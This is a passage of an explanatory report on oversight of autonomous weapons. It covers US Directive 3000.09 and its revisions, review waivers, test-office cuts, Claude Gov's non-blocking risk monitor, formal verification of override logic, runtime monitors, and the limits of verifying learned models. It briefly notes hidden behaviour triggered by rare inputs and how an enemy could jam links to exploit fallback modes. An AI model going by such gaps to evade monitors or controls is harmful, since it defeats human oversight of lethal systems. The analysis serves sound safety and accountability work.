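A trained refusal is harder for a customer to remove than a written rule, because it is spread through the model's parameters and has no off switch. It is also less predictable, because the model may respond differently when the same request is reworded. A tester can therefore estimate how often the model refuses but can't prove that it always will.

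The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. An inspector with access to the Department's systems might find the scores useful, but they would not show whether anyone had acted on them.

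None of this makes Claude a weapon's machine-ethics component. A language model that summarises intelligence reports may have no information about the attack that follows, and so be unable to check it. In the hospital robot's notation, a model that helped choose targets would contribute to P, the proposal to fire, and not to C, the constraint. If it refused, other software or a person could still propose the same shot, and only C could block it.

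## The United States directive on autonomous weapons and its testers

If a contract allows "all lawful uses" of a product, the main American limit on autonomous weapons, apart from the law itself, is a Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09. It contains rules on how to design and test these weapons and who has to approve them, but it doesn't ban them. The rules bind only the department, which can rewrite them.

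The Department of Defense issued the latest confirmed public version of the directive in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that aren't weapons. Software that only recommends targets to a person probably counts as a non-weapon system, even if the person accepts nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon would require a new definition.

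### Requirements for the design

The directive's best-known clause requires builders to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise that judgment hours earlier, when deciding where and when to launch. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so reviewers have to decide what it means for each weapon.

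The clause on limits is easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before going on. Let T mean that the weapon is still within those limits and I that the operator has given new input. With P for a proposed attack and C for the constraints, as before:

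attacks = P and C and (T or I)

When the radio link fails, condition I can no longer become true, so the weapon may keep attacking until it reaches its limits and must then stop. The hospital robot's bad lost-link mode, in which it fires whenever P is true, would break this rule because it contains no T. A builder could comply by adding a clock and a map boundary, but the robot would still ignore the hospital until the clock ran out. The clause on limits doesn't require the lost-link mode to keep C, so that requirement would have to come from the general duties to follow the law of war and to protect people who aren't targets.

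Operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, and weapons with AI must allow someone to disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways. These provisions cover the stop override, but the directive has no matching rule for a release override, such as a second key or a message to lawyers. A machine-ethics component is also a function of the system, so a clear procedure for switching it off would satisfy the clause on deactivation.

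The directive doesn't require a fail-safe design, so a weapon that keeps attacking after a failure can comply. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. Builders must reduce the resulting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, but they don't have to achieve the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

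An engagement is "unintended" here if commanders or operators did not intend it. If an officer deliberately used a release override to attack a working hospital, the attack could be a war crime without being an unintended engagement, so a test programme that measures only unintended engagements would miss it.

Builders must also protect the weapons against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Since 2023 they have had to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit. This lets the department's own staff inspect those technologies and data sources but gives outsiders no right to see them.

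### The lost-communications rule

In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required builders to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule remained, word for word, after the department made administrative changes to the directive in 2017.

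In the notation for drones, H means that a human chose the target. The rule allowed a weapon that lost its link to continue with that target (P and H and C) but not to search for a new one (P and C). This was a condition for avoiding senior review, so builders who wanted a drone to search for targets after losing its link could still ask three senior officials to approve it.

The 2023 version no longer contains that sentence, but a semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review only if its builders intend none of its modes to work autonomously. A drone designed to search for targets when an enemy jams its link therefore still needs approval, unless another exemption applies.

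The new test is broader in one way, because it covers every mode on every platform. It would apply to a crewed vehicle that starts choosing targets when a camera fails, which the 2012 sentence did not cover. But it is harder to check from the outside. Under the old rule, a tester could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked something its operator hadn't chosen, and one such attack was enough to show a breach. Now the builder can answer that nobody intended the weapon to do that, and the attack then counts as a failure whose probability must be acceptably low.

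| Matter | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule, but any intended autonomous mode can trigger senior review |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised defence of crewed sites and platforms | Also supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, and defence by networked weapons located elsewhere |
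| New modes after the initial operational tests | Must undergo testing | Undergo testing as the director of operational testing directs |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, but a separate clause still requires a legal review |

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called the new version the directive's first major update. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on developing these weapons.

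### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

Before a weapon goes into service, its developers must verify and validate its hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Tests of a radio-controlled weapon should include jamming.

The directive requires appropriate testing of further changes to the system after the initial operational tests, to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states and for changes in the state transition matrix, a table of how the system can move from one state to another. This is the part of the directive closest to fallback logic. If the hospital robot has a normal mode, a lost-link mode and a locked mode, there are six possible transitions between modes. An update that adds a camera-failure mode raises the number to 12. The builders may rule some of these out, but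 somebody has to check that the software prevents them.

The 2012 directive required tests of every new or revised operating state. The 2023 text adds the words "as directed by" the test director before that requirement. The director can therefore match the amount of testing to the risk, which is sensible for a minor update, but the protection now depends on the director's office having enough people to notice the update and ask for tests.

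It is also unclear whether a changed setting counts as a change to the system. When somebody sets the robot's 200-metre radius to zero, the program and its modes stay the same, so a comparison of software versions would not show the change. An auditor would have to check whether the test plan treats mission settings as part of the weapon.

The directive also requires tests of whether engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data. This is sensible because they may need to correct a fault during a war, but a weapon that its owners can change quickly also needs to be rechecked more often.

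The department's newer software rules might help with that. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, as of September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and versions they used to write or test the software. An inspector with access to those records could trace where a faulty change came from, though the records wouldn't show whether the human reviewer had understood the change.

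### Senior review and ways around it

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt groups need approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must confirm, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the intended limits and that testing reflects possible enemy action.

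A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. A working group can advise on whether a review is needed, but only if the military organisation concerned asks it to. The group's members are all federal employees or serving military personnel.

The largest exemption for lethal weapons covers supervised systems that defend places or platforms with people on board against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower control. These systems may target only materiel (equipment). The 2023 version extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A new weapon like Patriot could qualify because its intended targets are missiles. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, so a risk of mistaking a crewed aircraft for a missile wouldn't by itself disqualify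 the weapon.

Supervising a weapon from a distance also requires a working connection. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a system failure. A networked gun that keeps firing after losing its connection arguably no longer fits that definition, though the directive doesn't address this case directly.

The department's acquisition guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. Without specific approval, commanders may not later use or modify the weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. This rule would apply if a unit switched on a dormant search mode in the field, but it could be enforced only if someone higher up found out.

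The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in urgent cases. Testing and a legal review are still required, but the waiver removes the step at which three senior officials confirm that both were done, so a missed test is more likely to go unnoticed.

Nobody outside the Defense Department can tell how well the directive works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported no further answer that October. The department may have held no reviews because every weapon was exempt or unfinished, or it may have held several in secret.

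### What changed in 2026

Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 set out an AI strategy for the whole department and included the "any lawful use" term that led to the dispute with Anthropic. Human Rights Watch has written that the memo "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment.

The January memo does not appear to have removed the requirement. The contract term concerns what AI suppliers must accept, while the directive concerns how the department designs and approves weapons. On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which, according to CSIS, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, described the 2023 directive as the core Pentagon policy in a letter to Hegseth and asked what would protect people if a revision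 curtailed human judgment. Neither document would make much sense if the January memo had already removed the requirement.

The worry still has some basis. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the January order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the board might be able to waive parts of it for a particular project without changing its text. An auditor would have to ask for the board's decisions as well as the deputy secretary's waivers.

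The Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military officers, approved new targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, its new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be equivalent to switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The chapter says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

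This doctrine does not repeal the human-judgment clause either, because the 2023 directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to develop doctrine on these weapons that complies with the directive. The new chapter is better evidence of what the military is preparing for than of what it now permits.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". But in 2023 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, named Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as examples of autonomous systems that the department had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop. Both statements can be true only if those older systems don't count as "AI technologies", in which case the assurance about AI doesn't cover them.

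The deadline for the new directive was 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September. Apparently no replacement was public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the department may have signed a revision without publishing it, since it doesn't have to do both on the same day. The targeting doctrine was two months old before Bloomberg reported on it, although it wasn't classified. Congress should learn of a change sooner than the public, because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify congressional committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

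### Faster approval

In his letter, Gallego also asked about any revision that would speed up fielding or shorten testing. He said he was concerned about the danger to American troops and their allies, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he asked about specific precautions. A hurried test can miss a fault that kills the weapon's own side, as the Patriot friendly-fire deaths show, so testing matters for the safety of friendly troops as well as enemy civilians.

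The department has already sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026. Reviewers must use another organisation's test results where they apply, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim permission while the longer paperwork continues. The order didn't change the rules on operational use. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

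Many such weapons could fall under the exemption for supervised defence. For those, the ordinary reviews that the order shortens are the main check before use. Reusing test results is reasonable when two units have identical weapons, but the settings and fallback modes have to be identical too. A gun that passed its tests on a remote base might have a wider firing zone, or respond differently to a lost link, when another unit installs it near a town.

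The order requires commanders to weigh delay as a risk, which is fair when drones are already killing soldiers. It also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. A reviewer who says no must therefore defend the decision to people who want the weapon, which could discourage justified refusals.

Hegseth is also planning a new command for autonomous warfare. In July he created the post of manager for uncrewed systems, which reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). According to the National Law Review, the manager's office is now to try out a purchasing process that stresses rapid testing and fielding. A separate task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Only the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority,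 and the House had not agreed to this.

A command that uses the weapons would know what to test, and its soldiers would find problems that a distant office might miss. But it would be judging weapons that its own leaders had promised to deliver. The project's deadline for initial operations is 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It isn't yet clear whether those authorities would include testing, or whether the existing test director would keep the final say.

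### What Congress's investigators found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress, so it is independent of the military and the weapons' builders. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the best-known public review of how well American weapons resist hacking. GAO examined the Defense Department's security tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials. It didn't hack any weapons itself, and the review wasn't specifically about autonomous ones.

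Testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. Another programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier assessment had identified. Some officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed certain results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably only a fraction of the total, because the tests had been limited.

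The uncorrected weaknesses are the most worrying finding for override logic, because discovering a fault protects nobody unless the programme fixes it. The results are old, though, and they don't show how often an enemy could get into a weapon in combat or reach the software that holds its constraints.

In a 2021 follow-up report, GAO found that the department had improved its testing and guidance, but some of the contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the department signed them. Testers then have no written requirement to check, which makes verification difficult from the start. If a contract doesn't specify who may change the constraints, the builder can truthfully claim to have met every term without limiting who can change them.

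### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes buying weapons would judge the tests. The office leaves most testing to others. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves the operational test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard. It also sets the rules for collecting data after fielding, and its director decides how much retesting a new mode needs.

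In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 government staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely because the armed services have their own test organisations, but those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. The office was set up to give a second opinion from outside the services.

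With 46 staff instead of 94, the office has about half as many people per programme if the number of programmes stays the same. It could maintain the quality of its work by overseeing fewer programmes, or it could oversee them all less closely. The effect on autonomous weapons is hard to measure from outside because the evidence would be test plans that nobody questioned and updates for which nobody ordered new tests, and the department doesn't normally publish either.

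### What stays secret

An outsider who wanted to verify the directive's safeguards on a particular weapon would need at least the following:

- The source code, to see whether every mode calls the machine-ethics component.
- The mode settings and constraint values loaded for actual missions.
- The senior approvals, the written exemptions and any waivers.
- The full test results, including the failures and what the programme did about them.

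The public usually gets none of these for a specific weapon. Congress gets somewhat more, because the defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the department to report to it through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Such a report can show that officials waived a review, but it can't replace an inspection of the code.

The department has a strong argument for keeping much of this secret. An enemy who knew that a drone turned back after losing its link could try to jam the link to make it retreat. One who knew how certain the system had to be to identify a vehicle could try to keep its vehicles just below that threshold. Publishing the weaknesses that testers found would help attackers until engineers had fixed them, which GAO's evidence suggests may take years.

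This argument is much weaker for the number of reviews and waivers. An enemy would learn little from knowing that the deputy secretary had granted two waivers in a year, as long as the department didn't name the weapons. Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that more openness would build trust and make it easier to hold people accountable under the policy. Even a bare count would show whether senior review was in regular use or almost never applied.

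GAO's 2018 review also shows that auditors can examine sensitive test results and publish their findings without identifying the weapons. People with security clearances who don't report to the secretary of defense could audit fallback modes in the same way. They would need access to the mission settings as well as the test reports, because a weapon can pass its tests with a radius of 200 metres and then be used in combat with the radius set to zero.

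## Proving and testing override logic

Some override logic is small enough to check completely by hand. One example is the exclusive-or rule in Arkin's design, under which a single operator override reverses the governor's setting. An engineer who wanted to rely on the stop command might try to prove that once the operator has ordered a stop, the weapon does not fire until the operator withdraws the order.

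The rule has only four states. In the two with the override off, the governor's setting stands. In the two with it on, the setting is reversed, so the operator can stop a shot that the governor permits. But if the governor then changes its setting, the same override has the opposite effect:

| Event | Governor's setting | Override | Final permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor permits a shot at a truck | True | Off | True |
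| The operator orders a stop | True | On | False |
| An ambulance pulls up and the governor withdraws its permission | False | On | True |

In the last row, the weapon may fire even though the operator has ordered a stop and the governor has forbidden the shot. The same fault can also block a permitted shot. If two officers release a shot that the governor forbids, and the governor then permits it because the target has driven away from the hospital, the officers' override, which is still in force, cancels the permission.

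This inference takes the published table literally and assumes that an override stays on until someone cancels it. Arkin and colleagues don't describe such a sequence. In their text, a stop sets the permission to false, which is safer than reversing it, and a release needs two keys. Checks tied to the direction of the command would prevent the fault, because the software would register the operator's command as a stop and detect that nobody had supplied the keys for a release.

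The simplest repair is to give the two commands separate inputs:

Fire = (not Stop) and (Governor permits or Release)

This is the rule from the hospital robot's normal mode, leaving out the condition that the targeting software has proposed a shot. It has three inputs and therefore eight states:

| Stop | Release | Governor permits | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | No |
| Off | Off | Yes | Yes |
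| Off | On | No | Yes |
| Off | On | Yes | Yes |
| On | Off | No | No |
| On | Off | Yes | No |
| On | On | No | No |
| On | On | Yes | No |

The table proves the property because all four rows with stop on end in "No", so changing the governor's setting cannot make the weapon fire while stop is on. It also proves that the weapon never fires against the governor's verdict unless release is on.

Checking every row of the table doesn't prove that the rule is safe in use. Suppose two officers release one shot, the operator then orders a stop, and an hour later the operator lifts the stop. If nobody has cancelled the release, it now applies to the next target, even though the governor may be correctly blocking fire on that target. Every row of the table is still correct, because the fault lies in the order of events. A designer could prevent it by making each release expire after one engagement.

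### Searching every reachable state

Model checking finds such faults automatically. A state is a snapshot of everything the logic depends on, such as the current mode, the position of each switch and the governor's verdict. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every event that could happen next, records each new state, and repeats this until no new states appear. If it reaches a state that violates the required property, it reports the path that led there. For the exclusive-or rule, that path would be the three events in the ambulance table.

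The hospital robot needs a slightly larger model. If it has three modes (normal, lost-link and locked) and four yes-or-no conditions (a proposed shot, the constraint, release and stop), there are at most 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. The property to check is that, in every mode, the robot does not fire when the constraint forbids it unless release is on. The search would find a violation when the link fails while the targeting software is proposing a forbidden shot, because the lost-link mode never checks the constraint.

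A person could find that fault by reading two lines of logic. The method is more useful when a program has dozens of modes written by several teams.

### The robot, the humans and the hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a machine-ethics component for small laboratory robots. The component, called a consequence engine, simulates each action open to the robot, predicts what would happen to the robot and to people nearby, and keeps only the least harmful actions. Winfield and others had built the original and tested it on real robots, with other robots playing humans heading for a hole. The robot could divert a "human" by moving into its path, although it normally had to avoid collisions. It succeeded every time with one human, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

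A model checker can't search the endless possible positions on a real floor. Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the engine in the programming language Java and placed it in a simulated grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Their checker, AJPF, runs the program itself along every possible path, so nobody has to write a separate model of the program. The results were mixed:

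- The robot always reached its goal.
- They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human.
- If the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall. They proved this for both humans.
- A second checker, which calculates probabilities, showed that one human never fell and the other fell with a probability of 0.71875.

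The proof about rescues and the 72 per cent chance of a fall describe the same program. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever the second human got into danger, the hole was in the way. The proof covers only cases with a safe path, so it held even when the human fell. A buyer who heard only about the proof would badly overestimate the robot. Similarly, engineers could prove that a weapon never fires at a hospital it has recognised, even if the weapon seldom recognises hospitals.

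Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference from the physical experiments mainly to the crude grid, so the 72 per cent figure is not a prediction about real robots.

The paper's explanation of the rescue property also differs from its printed formula. The explanation applies "always" to the whole statement. The formula applies it only to the condition, so it means only that if the human is always in danger and the robot always has a path, the human never falls. A run in which the danger starts at the second step would satisfy the formula even if the human fell, because the human was not always in danger. The explanation probably gives the intended meaning, but an auditor would want to see the formula that the checker received.

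Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. It chose among four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into it, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 in total. The engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. It accepted a predicted fall by the robot only when every alternative led to a fall by the human or the robot, or to a collision for the human. These results are more useful to an auditor than those from the grid because they hold wherever the robot is, as long as its predictions are right.

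The verification doesn't cover the program on the original robots. That program added up weighted scores, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the verification involved converting those scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it. The rebuilt engine also looked only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that left it with only harmful ones.

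In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote an ethical module in Python, tried it on real robots, and built a translator that turned the same code into a model for AJPF. They report verifying that the module obeyed Isaac Asimov's three laws, which they chose because the laws are familiar, not because they are a workable ethical code. Engineers still have to trust the translator, but they no longer have to trust a person to rewrite the program by hand for verification.

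Bremner and colleagues concede that in an unpredictable world nobody can prove that such a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts "for the right reasons". The hospital robot may pass that test even if it fires on a clinic that it mistakes for a barracks.

### An ethical fallback mode

The work closest to a weapon's fallback logic is *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, which describes software for a civilian drone. The software follows ordinary plans that engineers have already checked against the rules for pilots. If no plan fits, or a plan isn't working, it requests new routes from a separate planner, which labels each route with the ethical concerns it might violate. It then chooses the route whose worst possible violation is least serious, and uses the number of violations to help break ties.

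In one scenario, the drone's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. If it turns left, it may damage itself and the runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff. If it continues straight, it may hit a crewed aircraft crossing the runway. The designers ranked a collision with a crewed aircraft as the most serious outcome, followed by harm to people, damage to airport equipment and damage to the drone, so the drone turns left.

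Dennis and colleagues verified that the software chooses an unethical plan only when it has no plan that is more ethical. They returned to the subject in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). According to Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), they varied the situation for the checker by trying every combination of violated concerns and by changing which plans were available and which succeeded. One result was that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.

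The first aircraft paper also contains an error that such a proof would not catch. Its text gives more serious concerns higher numbers, with hitting a crewed aircraft ranked 4 and damaging the drone ranked 1. The code printed for the brake failure reverses these numbers, although the code for another scenario agrees with the text. This is probably a misprint, since the drone turned left rather than towards the crewed aircraft. But a program that applied the text's rule to the misprinted numbers would drive towards the crewed aircraft while still choosing the least serious violation according to its ranking.

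The software's purpose is to choose among several plans, although Nallur claims that this method allows only one. His objection about foreseen contexts is stronger, because the designers assumed they knew every context in advance. They treated each phase of flight, such as landing or taxiing, as a context. A weapon's designers would also have to list its contexts, including those an enemy tries to create.

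### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work gives engineers better ways to write down what they want to prove. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligation, permission and prohibition with statements about time. This would suit the stop command, since the required property concerns what happens after the operator gives it. The paper also describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who sort actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden before model checking, much as Arkin's governor separates obligations from prohibitions. *Formal Raising* itself proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. That could catch a bad rule earlier, but every later change would still need checking.

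*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) deals with decisions about risk. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, which suits "the hospital is close" better than a sharp cutoff at 200 metres. But a weapon either fires or doesn't, so someone still has to choose the degree of closeness at which it must not fire.

The same work describes the ethical Turing test, a validation method that Anderson and others advocate. It compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This could expose a bad specification that a proof would not reveal, such as the reversed ranking. But the test can cover only the dilemmas that somebody thinks to include, and an ethicist's answers don't show whether the weapon's sensors would recognise the situation.

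*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop whose participants included Dennis and Fisher, concludes that assurance for autonomous systems in general remains unresolved. It recommends combining methods, for example by using model checking on one part of a system and experiments on another.

### Why tests miss fallback branches

Tests can include the camera, the radio and the gun, which a proof about the logic leaves out. But testers can run only a sample of the possible missions, and rare modes may hardly appear in that sample.

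Suppose a weapon's behaviour depends on 20 two-way conditions, such as whether the link works, whether the map has loaded and whether the operator has pressed stop. These conditions have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer can quickly check simple logic for all of them, but testing each one in the field would take about 287 years at ten trials a day.

Testers estimate a failure rate from a sample of trials. If a weapon fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. If engineers then change the program to fix the fault, the earlier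 trials are weaker evidence about the new version.

Each of those trials has to run the branch being tested. If one random mission in 200 enters the lost-link mode, 30,000 trials of that mode take about 6 million missions.

A modest test programme can miss a serious fault. Suppose a weapon's lost-link mode fails one time in 10, and one test mission in 200 loses its link. The weapon will then fail this way once in 2,000 test missions on average, so there is about a 61 per cent chance that a programme of 1,000 missions will include no such failures. If an enemy then jams 70 of every 100 missions, as in the earlier example with drones, the same weapon will fail in about seven of every 100 missions.

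Directed testing avoids most of this waste. Testers cut the link in every trial, so they need 30,000 missions instead of 6 million, and they can run many of them in simulation. They can also choose which conditions to combine. For 20 yes-or-no conditions, as few as eight well-chosen tests cover every combination of values for any two conditions, although they may miss a fault that requires three conditions at once. A model checker can supply the sequences of events that lead to a rare branch.

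A staged failure has to resemble the real one. Unplugging the antenna cuts the link completely, but jamming may make it come and go, causing the weapon to switch repeatedly between modes. Simulated trials that all use the same faulty map don't provide independent evidence about the map's accuracy, however many are run.

The workshop report describes civilian work on a fallback mode, in which engineers studied how a drone that inspects underground mines could return and land safely after losing its signal. They analysed the hazards, then used laboratory experiments and a simulated mine. Physical trials still matter, as another example in the report shows. In simulation, a robot arm for catching space debris appeared to meet some requirements that it could not fully meet with real hardware.

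### Runtime monitors

Engineers can't prove or test everything in advance, so they may add a runtime monitor. This small, separate program watches the main program while the system runs and blocks or replaces its output when the main program is about to break a stated limit.

A well-known example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the American F-16 fighter, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. The pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick.

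The hospital robot could have a monitor at the last connection before the gun. For any mode that requests a shot:

fires = request and not Stop and (the line of fire clears every mapped hospital, or Release)

This would correct the faulty lost-link mode even if no one found the fault, because the monitor checks every request, wherever it comes from. The monitor is also simple enough for engineers to verify its logic completely, which they may be unable to do for the targeting software.

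*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests using such checks as a wrapper around a high-risk system, to suppress dangerous manoeuvres. In the space-debris project, engineers deliberately introduced faults and the monitors detected them. In a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a worker. Because nobody can recall a bullet, a weapon's monitor has to finish its check before the gun fires.

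Monitors have limits in weapons that the aircraft example doesn't show. For an aircraft about to hit the ground, climbing is almost always safe, but a weapon that holds fire may leave a patrol exposed. The monitor may also use the same out-of-date map as the main program, so neither can account for the new clinic.

The two overrides also differ in who bears the risk. A pilot who wrongly overrides the collision system will probably die in the crash and so has a strong reason to be careful, whereas an operator who wrongly releases a weapon endangers other people. Even if a single switch is reasonable in the cockpit, that doesn't justify letting one person release a weapon.

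### What remains unproved

A proof about override logic starts from statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a hospital". The system has to derive these statements from camera images and map coordinates. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into such statements, and the proof doesn't show that the designers chose a good one.

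A typical property of this kind, from Dennis's slides, is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. The property covers only what the agent believes and tries because the sensors may miss the obstacle and the brakes may fail. For a weapon, the corresponding property is that if the software has registered a stop command, it will send the gun an order to hold fire. Engineers have to test the button, the radio and the gun's firing circuit separately.

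Learned components are even harder to verify. Existing tools can prove some properties of a trained neural network, the kind of program that now does most image recognition, and a regular competition compares these tools. According to the workshop report, the methods still work poorly on large networks and can express only a limited range of properties. Engineers might prove that slightly brightening a particular picture doesn't change the network's answer, but they can't prove that the network recognises every ambulance, because nobody has a formula that defines an ambulance in terms of pixels. A trained model may also have behaviour that only a rare input triggers, and neither ordinary tests nor inspection can reliably rule this out.

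The workshop report describes "shields", restrictions that engineers can add to software that learns by trial and error. Shields provably keep the software within stated safety rules during both training and use. The proof depends on a simplified model of the surroundings, and the report lists building a correct and useful model as an unsolved problem. This would be especially difficult for a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to make the surroundings unpredictable.

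The specification may also be wrong. Dennis describes an imaginary smart home that does not evacuate its occupants during a fire. Its designers gave safety a value of 10 and making people leave the house a value of −1, meaning slightly bad. They also programmed an ethical principle that forbids intending any bad consequence, even for a good end. Leaving the house is the means to safety, so the software apparently classifies it as an intended bad consequence. Each value looks reasonable by itself, and the software follows the principle correctly.

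Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, argue that collecting values from the people affected is not enough to guarantee a correct system. Dennis suggests adding "sanity checks", simple properties that should hold whatever the ethical reasoning concludes, such as an overriding safety requirement. For a weapon, one such check would be that a stop command always prevents firing. These checks can expose a bad specification, but only if someone has thought of the right one.

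Engineers may have no adequate specification of the laws of war to verify a weapon against. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons and military AI, reports that attempts to translate rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software have mostly failed because the rules are so complex. Engineers can verify that a weapon obeys a table of permitted damage, as in Arkin's design, but that doesn't show that the table is lawful.

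### The halting problem

Englert and colleagues argue that there is also a mathematical limit. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

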